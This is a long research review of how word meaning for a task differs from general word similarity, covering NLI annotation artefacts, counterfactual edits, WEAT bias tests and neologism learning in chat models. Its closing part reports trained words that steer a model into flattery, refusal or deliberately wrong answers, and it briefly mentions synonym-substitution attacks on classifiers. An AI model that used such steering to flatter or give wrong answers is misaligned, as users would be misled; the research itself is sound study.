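The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. By this measure, "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat" were the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. "Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" traces them to shortcuts that the crowd workers took when writing sentences. Most captions describe someone doing something, so a worker could contradict almost any of them by writing that the person was asleep or that nobody was there. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because many of the photos showed dogs.

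Patterns like these, which come from how people produced a dataset and not from the task itself, are known as annotation artefacts. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured them as the share of a word's uses that had a given label. These are some of their figures for SNLI, where about a third would be expected by chance:

| Word in the hypothesis | Labelled contradiction | Uses counted |
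|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 52 |
| empty | 93% | 28 |
| alone | 90% | 50 |
| sleeping | 88% | 108 |
| cat | 84% | 49 |
| driving | 81% | 53 |

Neither paper reports the cosine between "nobody" and "sleeping", but the two words are used in mostly different ways in ordinary text. Other words signalled other labels. "Tall" appeared in neutral hypotheses 93% of the time, probably because workers added details that the caption didn't mention.

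These associations depend on the dataset. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that in MedNLI, a dataset of clinical sentences, words suggesting normal results and good health are associated with the contradiction label. A model trained on MedNLI could therefore learn a task meaning for "normal" that a model trained on photo captions probably would not.

Data written by language models also has this problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. BERT was right 88% of the time on these and 72% of the time on SNLI's own test set, which suggests that GPT-4 took many of the same shortcuts as the human workers. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model still relied most on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" to recognise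 contradictions.

### Do trained models rely on these words?

A model doesn't necessarily use an association in its training data, particularly if it also receives the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with the models relying on artefacts, but the hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons.

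Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tested the effect of individual words more directly. They first needed a better way to find artefacts, because a rare word can have a lopsided share of labels by luck. They used the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p̂ is the share of a word's n uses that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 in SNLI. A word with all five of its uses in contradictions has a z of only 3.2. A word with 10,000 uses, 36% of them in contradictions, has a z of 5.7. With 28,000 words to test, the paper's strict cut-off works out at about 5, so only the common word counts as an artefact. By this measure SNLI contains a very large number of artefacts, including words as ordinary as "for" and "to", which signal neutral hypotheses.

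They then gave an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For each label, the model's average probability was higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had therefore learned the associations, at least to some extent. Gardner and colleagues used single words because automatic swaps would have turned most sentences into nonsense, but they acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

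*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. Models that read both sentences still used the premise, even when artefacts in the hypothesis strongly suggested the old label. However, a larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such artefacts, depending on the task and the data.

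*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) helps show how strong this reliance can be. Workers rewrote SNLI premises to make each of the two other labels correct, but left the hypotheses unchanged. The accuracy of a network trained only on hypotheses fell from 69.0% on the original pairs to 15.4% on the rewritten ones, almost exactly the 15.5% expected from the design. When the network guesses the original label correctly, it is wrong on both rewritten pairs, and when it guesses wrongly, it is right on one of the two. It guessed wrongly on 31% of the original pairs, so its expected accuracy on the rewritten pairs is half of that.

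BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI and given both sentences, fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when the premises were rewritten. It evidently used the premise, since otherwise it would have scored close to 15%. But the large drop suggests that it also relied heavily on the hypothesis. Some of the drop may have another cause, because even BERT models trained on rewritten premises scored only about 65% on them.

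### Edits that reverse the correct label

A swap test measures how much the output changes but not whether it should have changed. Researchers can test both by editing an example so that its correct label changes. Kaushik and colleagues did this for sentiment by asking workers to reverse the verdict of IMDB film reviews with no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

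They trained classifiers either on 3,400 original reviews or on an equal number made up of originals and their edited versions. These are the percentages they labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Originals only: original reviews | Originals only: edited reviews | Both kinds: original reviews | Both kinds: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 85.1 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Recurrent network | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
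| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A classifier that ignored the edits would score much lower than the roughly 50% that Kaushik and colleagues compare with random guessing. The linear classifier would have scored only 15% on the edited reviews by ignoring them. Given its actual score, it must have correctly changed its answer for at least 39% of the reviews, and BERT must have done so for at least 76%. BERT's sentiment judgements therefore depended mostly on words that people also considered decisive.

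The linear classifiers had also given large weights to words that have little to do with quality. "Romantic", "lives" and "both" counted as positive, while "horror", "script" and "minutes" counted as negative. Workers left these words in place when they reversed a review's sentiment. "Horror" then appeared in both the positive and negative versions of a review, so it stopped predicting the label when the classifier trained on both. This is good evidence that some of a word's task meaning comes from accidents of the training data, and that different data can remove that part.

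The classifiers may have learned to recognise edited text, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. But training on both also raised BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits only for testing, and extended the approach to ten datasets. Experts, in most cases the people who had created the dataset, made small changes to test examples that usually changed the right answer. They worked without consulting a model, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every example right. These are five of the results, in percentages:

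| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| What a prepositional phrase refers to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Some edits replaced only one word. For example, changing "once" to "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of the two events. Both words are common conjunctions about time, so a model that relied on general similarity might well miss the difference.

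People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. But most edits changed several words at once, so a model's scores do not show which word it missed. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors but cannot prove that it has none, because they cover only a few of the possible changes.

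Later work raised doubts about always reversing the label. Under simplifying assumptions, *Competency Problems* proves that edits remove word artefacts from biased data only if they change the label about half the time or change every feature, which is impractical. The edits to the yes-or-no questions came close to the half-the-time rate, and few artefacts remained in the edited questions. Every IMDB edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artefacts as the originals. This does not contradict Kaushik and colleagues' result for "horror", which came from training on the original and edited reviews together.

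In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, with more varied and natural wording. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings more than human edits did. But this freedom is a disadvantage for measuring task meaning, because changing more words makes it harder to tell which one changed the output.

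### What can spoil a swap test

A replacement word may not fit the sentence, or may fit only in another sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines a method for fooling classifiers by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the relevant sense and "urge" under another, but "I highly urge it" makes little sense. Of 26,600 replacements in news articles, only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, because an automatic tool assigned the senses and WordNet's distinctions between senses are very fine. Even so, a researcher who relied on automatic synonyms would often be measuring how the model responds to a strange sentence.

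Neighbours in a vector space are not reliable replacements either. Chiang and Lee looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. On average, the list contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in another sense and no antonyms. About 27 of the 30 words were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took more care to avoid swaps that ruin a sentence, such as replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. They discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word phrase that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia, and asked three people to check each remaining one. Another control is to swap in a neutral word that fits equally badly. If the output changes just as much, the awkwardness probably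 caused the change.

Models often split rare words into several tokens, so a swap may also change the length of the input. A split word has no single static vector, so its general similarity to other words depends on how the researcher combines the vectors of its pieces. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) averages them. Researchers can avoid split words by choosing pairs in which both words are single tokens, but this excludes many rare words. The same paper finds that the vectors of the original and replacement words are furthest apart when the replacement is a random word that does not suit the context.

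Word frequency affects both measures. In one analysis in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), the cosine between two uses of a word in the same sense fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common would have a cosine about 0.1 lower. On the task, a model may treat two words alike only because one was too rare in the training data for it to learn the difference. Contrastive pairs should therefore be compared with other pairs of similar frequency.

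Negation complicates averaging the changes. In the invented hotel example, "not" reverses the effect of swapping "clean" and "dirty". With signed differences, the average change would be 0.40 instead of 0.69, because the negated sentence cancels part of the effect. The formula for T avoids this by ignoring the sign, but this also removes the information about which word is more positive. It is better to report negated sentences separately.

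Even without negation, a swap can matter in one sentence and not in another. *When do Words Matter?* (Wang and Culotta, 2018), a study of how word choice affects human readers, gives an example from Airbnb listings. Changing "shops" to "boutiques" in "There are plenty of shops nearby" could make the neighbourhood sound more expensive and the flat more desirable. The same change should matter less in "You can take a 10 minute ride to visit some shops", because those shops are not near the flat. The paper therefore defines the effect of a swap separately for each sentence. An average change of 0.2 could mean a change of 0.2 in every sentence, or of 0.8 in a quarter of them and none in the rest, so the spread is worth reporting too.

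### How common are contrastive pairs?

A few striking pairs show that general and task meaning can disagree, but not how often they do. A vocabulary of 28,000 words contains about 392 million pairs, so a researcher could find a hundred dramatic examples whether the measures disagreed for 1% of pairs or for half of them. Picking the pairs with the largest measured effects also tends to exaggerate those effects, since some are large partly by chance. Testing the same pairs on new sentences would give a fairer estimate.

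To estimate a rate, researchers would need to define a group of pairs, such as all pairs of adjectives with a cosine above 0.6, and sample from it at random. They would also need to choose the sentences and the cut-off for low task similarity before seeing the results. For example, if 45 of 300 sampled pairs fell below the cut-off, the estimated rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 19%. The estimate would apply only to that model, task and set of sentences.

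No study appears to have correlated general similarity with task similarity across a large vocabulary. Glockner and colleagues come closest. They took premises from SNLI and replaced one word to make a hypothesis, as in "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar". This produced 8,193 pairs of sentences, 7,164 of them contradictions. One model, Decomposable Attention, kept its pretrained GloVe vectors frozen. Its accuracy on contradictions fell as the cosine between the two words rose:

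| Cosine between the two words | Contradictions recognised |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20.2% |

General similarity therefore helped predict how this model treated words. The model was more likely to miss a contradiction between two words when their pretrained vectors were similar. But accuracy is only a rough measure of task similarity, and the kind of word may explain part of the trend. The model was right on 85% of colour pairs but only 15% of country pairs and 2% of pairs of ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th". Colours were also much more common in the training data.

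ESIM, a model that fine-tunes its word vectors, correctly identified 40.2% of contradictions when the two words had never appeared in opposite halves of a contradiction during training. This rose to 70.6% when training included one to four such examples, and to 98.5% with a hundred or more. For this task, pretrained similarity may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a model treats word pairs it has not been trained on, but a poor guide for pairs that appeared often in training.

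General similarity also correlates with the predictions of language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews studies that compared each word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. Words closer to that average had lower surprisal in GPT-2 and GPT-3, meaning the models gave them higher probability, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.61. But these models were predicting ordinary text, and pretrained vectors also reflect ordinary text, so the result reveals little about models fine-tuned for other tasks.

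### Similarity as a classifier's mistakes

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, propose another measure that uses a classifier's output, called word confusion. They choose a set of words, such as "red", "green" and "blue", and collect sentences that contain them. They then train a classifier to identify each word from its contextual BERT vector. To measure how similar "burgundy" is to "red", they give the classifier BERT's vector for "burgundy" and record the probability it assigns to "red":

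sim(red, burgundy) = p(red | **e**_burgundy)

Unlike cosine, this measure can change depending on which word is compared to which. The classifier is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat", which matches how people judge similarity. The measure also agreed somewhat better than cosine with human ratings on three standard lists, including SimLex-999 (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.39) and WS-353 (0.67 against 0.54). But the cosines came from unstandardised BERT vectors, so cosine might have done better with standardised ones.

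Word confusion and swap tests both rely on a classifier, but they measure different things. Word confusion trains its classifier to name words from pretrained BERT vectors, not to perform a task such as sorting reviews, so it is mainly another way to measure general similarity. The choice of words the classifier can name can bring it closer to a task. With only "positive" and "negative" as options, it sorted a list of words by sentiment with an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for three cosine-based methods.

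The options also limit what the scores mean. The probabilities must add up to 1, so "refund" would receive a score for "red", "green" and "blue" even though it resembles none of them. If researchers applied the method to the vectors of a fine-tuned sentiment model, they might find that the method confuses "refund" with "cockroach". As with any probe, that would show that the vectors are hard to tell apart. Researchers would still need a swap test to find out whether the two words affect the label in the same way.

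## Whether associations in pretrained vectors predict a fine-tuned model's bias

According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), bias in a model's internal representations (intrinsic bias) does not always correlate with bias in its output (extrinsic bias), which has led some researchers to doubt that intrinsic measures are worth using. If pretrained vectors showed how a trained model treats words, stereotypes in the vectors should predict which groups of people the model treats worse. For example, a classifier using vectors in which "surgeon" is closer to "he" than to "she" should be more likely to overlook female surgeons.

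For years, researchers assumed that less biased word vectors lead to less biased applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. At the time, about a third of papers on bias in language processing were about word embeddings, but the team knew of no study that had confirmed the assumption.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

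The most common measure of stereotypes in word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts, but used cosines instead of reaction times. WEAT uses two lists of target words (X and Y), such as career words and family words, and two lists of attribute words (A and B), such as male words and female words.

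The first step is to calculate how much closer each target word w is to the male words than to the female ones:

s(w) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over B

The second step compares the two target lists and gives the effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

With target lists of equal length, d lies between −2 and 2. A positive value means that the career words lean more towards the male words than the family words do. Here is a small example with invented cosines:

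| Target word | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| office | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| home | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| wedding | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.12 |

The career words average 0.07 and the family words average −0.09, a difference of 0.16. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.085, gives an effect size of 1.87, which is close to the maximum.

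Lists this short could easily produce such a result by chance. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the usual safeguard, a permutation test. The test reassigns the target words to the two lists and checks how often the difference is at least as large. Two lists of two words allow only six assignments, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. The standard gender lists have eight words each, which allows 12,870 assignments.

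The effect size can be large even when the cosines differ little. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would also be a tenth as large, and the effect size would still be 1.87. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### Hundreds of models built on frozen vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors, raised or lowered the bias in them, and trained a new task model on each version. They changed the bias by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by applying Attract-Repel, which pulls the vectors of synonyms together and pushes those of antonyms apart. To reduce bias with Attract-Repel, they treated "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms and "she" and "analyst" as synonyms.

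One task was coreference resolution, working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to connect "she" with the farmer. The researchers measured bias as the difference in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that go against it. The other tasks were detecting hate speech in English and in Spanish tweets. For these, they compared performance on tweets about different groups.

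Across hundreds of models, no correlation between WEAT and bias in the task held in all conditions. Coreference models built on word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built on fastText showed none. For English hate speech, the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system caught) rose with WEAT when the researchers had changed the vectors with Attract-Repel, but fell with WEAT when they had changed the training text. In the Spanish models, gender bias did not correlate positively with WEAT in any condition.

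The vectors stayed frozen while the task models were trained, so changes to the vectors cannot explain the poor correlations. The explanation must be how the models used the vectors, what the two measures captured, or noise.

When the researchers prepared the Spanish version of WEAT, they found that the choice of words could distort the results. In an existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammatical gender. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

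### Matching the words to the task

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) argued that the original study had often compared two different biases. One of its WEAT word lists tested whether maths words are closer to male words than arts words are, while the coreference test checked whether the model assumes that doctors are men and secretaries are women. Vectors could easily contain one stereotype without the other.

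They therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data, using stereotypically male and female jobs as targets and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. For hate speech, they chose words typical of each group of tweets and of hateful and harmless ones. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the vectors, and found these rank correlations between WEAT and gender bias in the task:

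| Words used for WEAT | Coreference | English hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, the correlation rose from almost none to strong when Katô and Miyao used matched words to measure bias instead of the standard lists. Better measurement may not explain all of the increase, because they also used the matched words, plus their near neighbours, to raise and lower the bias. With the standard lists, they had changed the vectors for words about careers, maths and art, so the vectors for the jobs in the test may have varied much less.

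The matched test was also better at ranking embeddings than at showing whether a model was fair. When WEAT was zero, the coreference model's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, but they didn't test this explanation. Coreference is unusually close to what WEAT measures, since the model has to decide which job a pronoun goes with, and WEAT measures how close jobs are to pronouns. General similarity may therefore predict a model's behaviour well when the task depends on the relation between the two words being compared, but poorly when the output depends on the rest of the text.

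### Fine-tuned transformers

In these experiments, the word vectors were the only pretrained part of the model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether bias in a whole pretrained transformer, RoBERTa, carries over to classifiers fine-tuned from it. One classifier identified which of 28 occupations an online biography described. The other judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, and the researchers checked how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

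They measured bias in the pretrained model from its predictions, not from cosine similarities between word vectors. For occupations, they compared the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon". For identity terms, they had it complete sentences about people from each group and scored how negative the completions were.

Bias before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. But a RoBERTa model trained without pretraining had a pattern of bias very similar to the pretrained version's across occupations (a correlation of 0.93) and fairly similar across identity terms (0.64). Removing gender bias from the pretrained model's word vectors also made little difference. Surgeons' biographies that used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be labeled correctly as those that used "she".

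Steed and colleagues concluded that most of the correlation came from the fine-tuning data, which contained many of the same stereotypes as the pretraining text. In their regression for toxic comments, a 10% rise in an identity term's frequency in toxic training comments went with a 6.3% rise in false alarms. A large rise (one standard deviation) in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with a 3.7% rise. These figures do not show that the word counts themselves cause the bias. When the researchers balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's bias hardly changed.

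Pretraining mattered much more for words that were missing from the fine-tuning data. After the researchers removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained model's pattern of false alarms still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with 0.09 without pretraining. The pretrained model labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and the researchers suggest it learned this association from insults on the web. This agrees with the earlier finding that pretrained similarity is a better guide to pairs of words a model hasn't been trained on.

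In other experiments, changes made before the final round of training still affected the model's bias afterwards. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model to reduce bias, giving it a new classification layer, and fine-tuning it again without further measures against bias. The approach reduced bias in tests covering hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), changing the gender bias in the input vectors of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed its bias on later tasks. Associations in vectors can therefore affect behaviour, even if WEAT often predicts the size of the effect poorly.

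### Measuring bias inside the tuned model

A measurement taken after fine-tuning might predict behaviour better, because it would include what the model learned from the task. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa for occupation prediction and coreference, both on ordinary data and on data they had edited to reduce bias. They then compared two measures of gender bias inside the tuned models. One was a version of WEAT for contextual vectors. The other was how easily a probe could predict gender from the model's vectors.

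This table gives R², the share of the variation in a model's bias that each measure explained. The occupation rows concern how closely the recall gap between men and women in an occupation followed the share of women in it.

| Bias in the output | Gender probe | Contextual WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Occupations: recall gap | 0.05 | 0.04 |
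| Occupations: recall gap after retraining the classification layer | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The probe predicted bias in coreference well, but it was nearly useless for occupation classification until the researchers retrained the classification layer on the original, unedited biographies, keeping the rest of the model frozen. For the model trained on ordinary data, the correlation between the recall gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.76. For the model trained on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it was 0.32 before the layer was retrained and 0.70 afterward. The vectors evidently still contained the information about gender, but the first classification layer had learned to make less use of it.

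The researchers also trained a classification layer on balanced data without fine-tuning RoBERTa, and the correlation was only 0.15. A bias score calculated from RoBERTa's vectors could not have detected this improvement, because the vectors had not changed.

As Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have correlated with behaviour partly because it used the same data as the test of behaviour. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a follow-up in which the probe used sentences from a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). As with WEAT, the result depended heavily on the choice of words and sentences.

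### Tests on current language models

Newer evidence is also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises it as showing weak correlations in some studies of fine-tuning and stronger ones in studies of prompting and summarisation.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found some of the strongest correlations, in chat versions of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model took "he" to refer to the person in that job with how often it took "she" to. They measured this from the model's next-word predictions and again from its answers to multiple-choice questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. In Mistral and Falcon, the base model's bias correlated at more than 0.98 with that of the chat model trained from it.

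These results suggest that stereotypes can remain largely unchanged after general-purpose fine-tuning. However, both measures came from the model's predictions on the same kind of sentence, so the study does not show that cosines between word vectors would predict the answers.

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to assign words such as "wedding" and "office" to names such as Julia and Ben, and then to decide which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4's word assignments predicted its decisions better than a bias score based on embeddings did. The two measures of association correlated at only 0.36. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4's own vectors predict its decisions. GPT-4 also completed both tasks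 in one prompt, so its word assignments may have influenced its decisions.

Even associations that a model expresses openly may not affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames. He asked each model to divide 100 points between possible levels of social status for a person with a given surname. Gemini gave 62 more high-status points to surnames associated with the elite than to common ones. The models then scored applications that differed only in the name, for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid.

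In five of the eight models, including Gemini, the surname's effect on the score was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was only 0.20 across models, a very imprecise estimate because it rests on only eight models. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07.

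Bai and colleagues may have found more bias because their workshop question had no right answer and gave GPT-4 little information except the names. Abdullah X's applications contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most of the prompts included explicit scoring rules. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time than when they asked it to choose between two.

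### How far the results extend to other words

Most of this research uses pronouns, names, jobs and terms for social groups. In many of the tasks, these words should not affect the output, and developers often train chat models not to rely on them. But developers don't train a hotel-review classifier to ignore the difference between "clean" and "dirty". So even if pretrained vectors are a poor guide to how a model treats surnames, they could be a better guide to how it treats ordinary adjectives.

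The studies of static vectors also addressed a slightly different question, because they compared whole embeddings to see whether a more biased one led to a more biased model. An embedding's cosines could be good predictors of how one model treats two particular words even if its overall WEAT score predicted nothing. Steed and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing individual occupations and identity terms, but they did not use cosines.

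Gaps in performance can also reflect differences between texts. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' Spanish models detected hate speech against women more easily than other hate speech, perhaps because it contained more obvious slurs. A swap test would avoid this problem by changing only the word for the group.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, studied a much broader vocabulary of 5,000 common nouns in eight chat models. They repeatedly showed each model a noun with 16 others and asked it to pick the two most closely related to it. They counted two nouns as similar if the model made similar choices for both. On average, these similarities had a correlation of 0.43 with cosines between the model's own contextual vectors. The correlation for static fastText vectors was only 0.20, so they predicted a chat model's internal similarities less well than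 the model's own answers did.

Picking related words tests general meaning, so the 0.43 may be higher than it would be for a task such as sorting reviews. The vocabulary also contained only nouns, so it left out most of the opposites that pretrained embeddings handle poorly, such as "good" and "bad".

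## English words that chat models understand in unexpected ways

A chat model has no fixed set of labels, so a word's task meaning is its effect on the kind of answer the model writes. Researchers can measure this effect by adding the word to a request and scoring the answers for length, flattery, correctness or some other property. A few English words affect the answers in ways their ordinary meanings don't obviously explain.

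### Teaching a model a new word

The main evidence comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which tested a method called neologism learning on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. The method adds one new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, which starts as a copy of an existing word's vector. The researchers put the new word into requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer". The spelling "~short" is just a label for human readers, since the model receives only the word's vector. They pair each request with one answer that shows the desired behaviour and one ordinary answer. Training changes the vector until the model favours the answers that show the behaviour.

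Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven behaviours, using 700 questions with three sets of answers each, and tested the words on 100 other questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training answers it closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers averaged 90, so a word that brought the average down to about 439 would close half the gap.

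They also asked Gemma what each new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. In one version they asked for synonyms. In another they asked 12 open questions, such as what "~short" responses are like, and had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. To check these accounts, they replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or instruction and scored the answers again. They call this check plug-in evaluation, and it is a swap test in which the model supplies the replacement.

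| Behaviour | New word | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short answer | 105% | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Overusing "like" | 103% | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 13% | 24% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 25% | 39% | 83% |

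The new words and the long descriptions both worked well on average. Single synonyms did much worse, averaging 25%, and would have averaged 15% without one success, "statement" for single-sentence answers.

A description can score highly in plug-in evaluation without being accurate. The training data for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed replies. The long description was instead an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, yet it closed 127% of the gap. Gibberish and a plausible false date are both incorrect, but they are different behaviours. A description and a new word can therefore have similar effects on one score while differing in their effects on the rest of the answer.

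Gemini may also have influenced the descriptions. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about the word for overusing "like", many of its replies overused "like". The researchers suspect that Gemini's summary drew on this overuse as well as on Gemma's explanations of the word.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". They then tested "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, although the word seemed to have little to do with single sentences.

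Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that look odd or unrelated to people but consistently produce the behaviour in models. One example is "lack", which makes models give shorter answers. When Gemma was asked for "lack" answers, their mean length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no access to the new word itself, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

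The effect is large, closing about 65% of the gap to the training answers, but the average of 15.8 sentences is still far above their average of 1.2. In the later, more systematic test, "statement" lowered the average to 7.0 sentences and "assertion" lowered it to 13.1. Both are unsurprising words for a single sentence.

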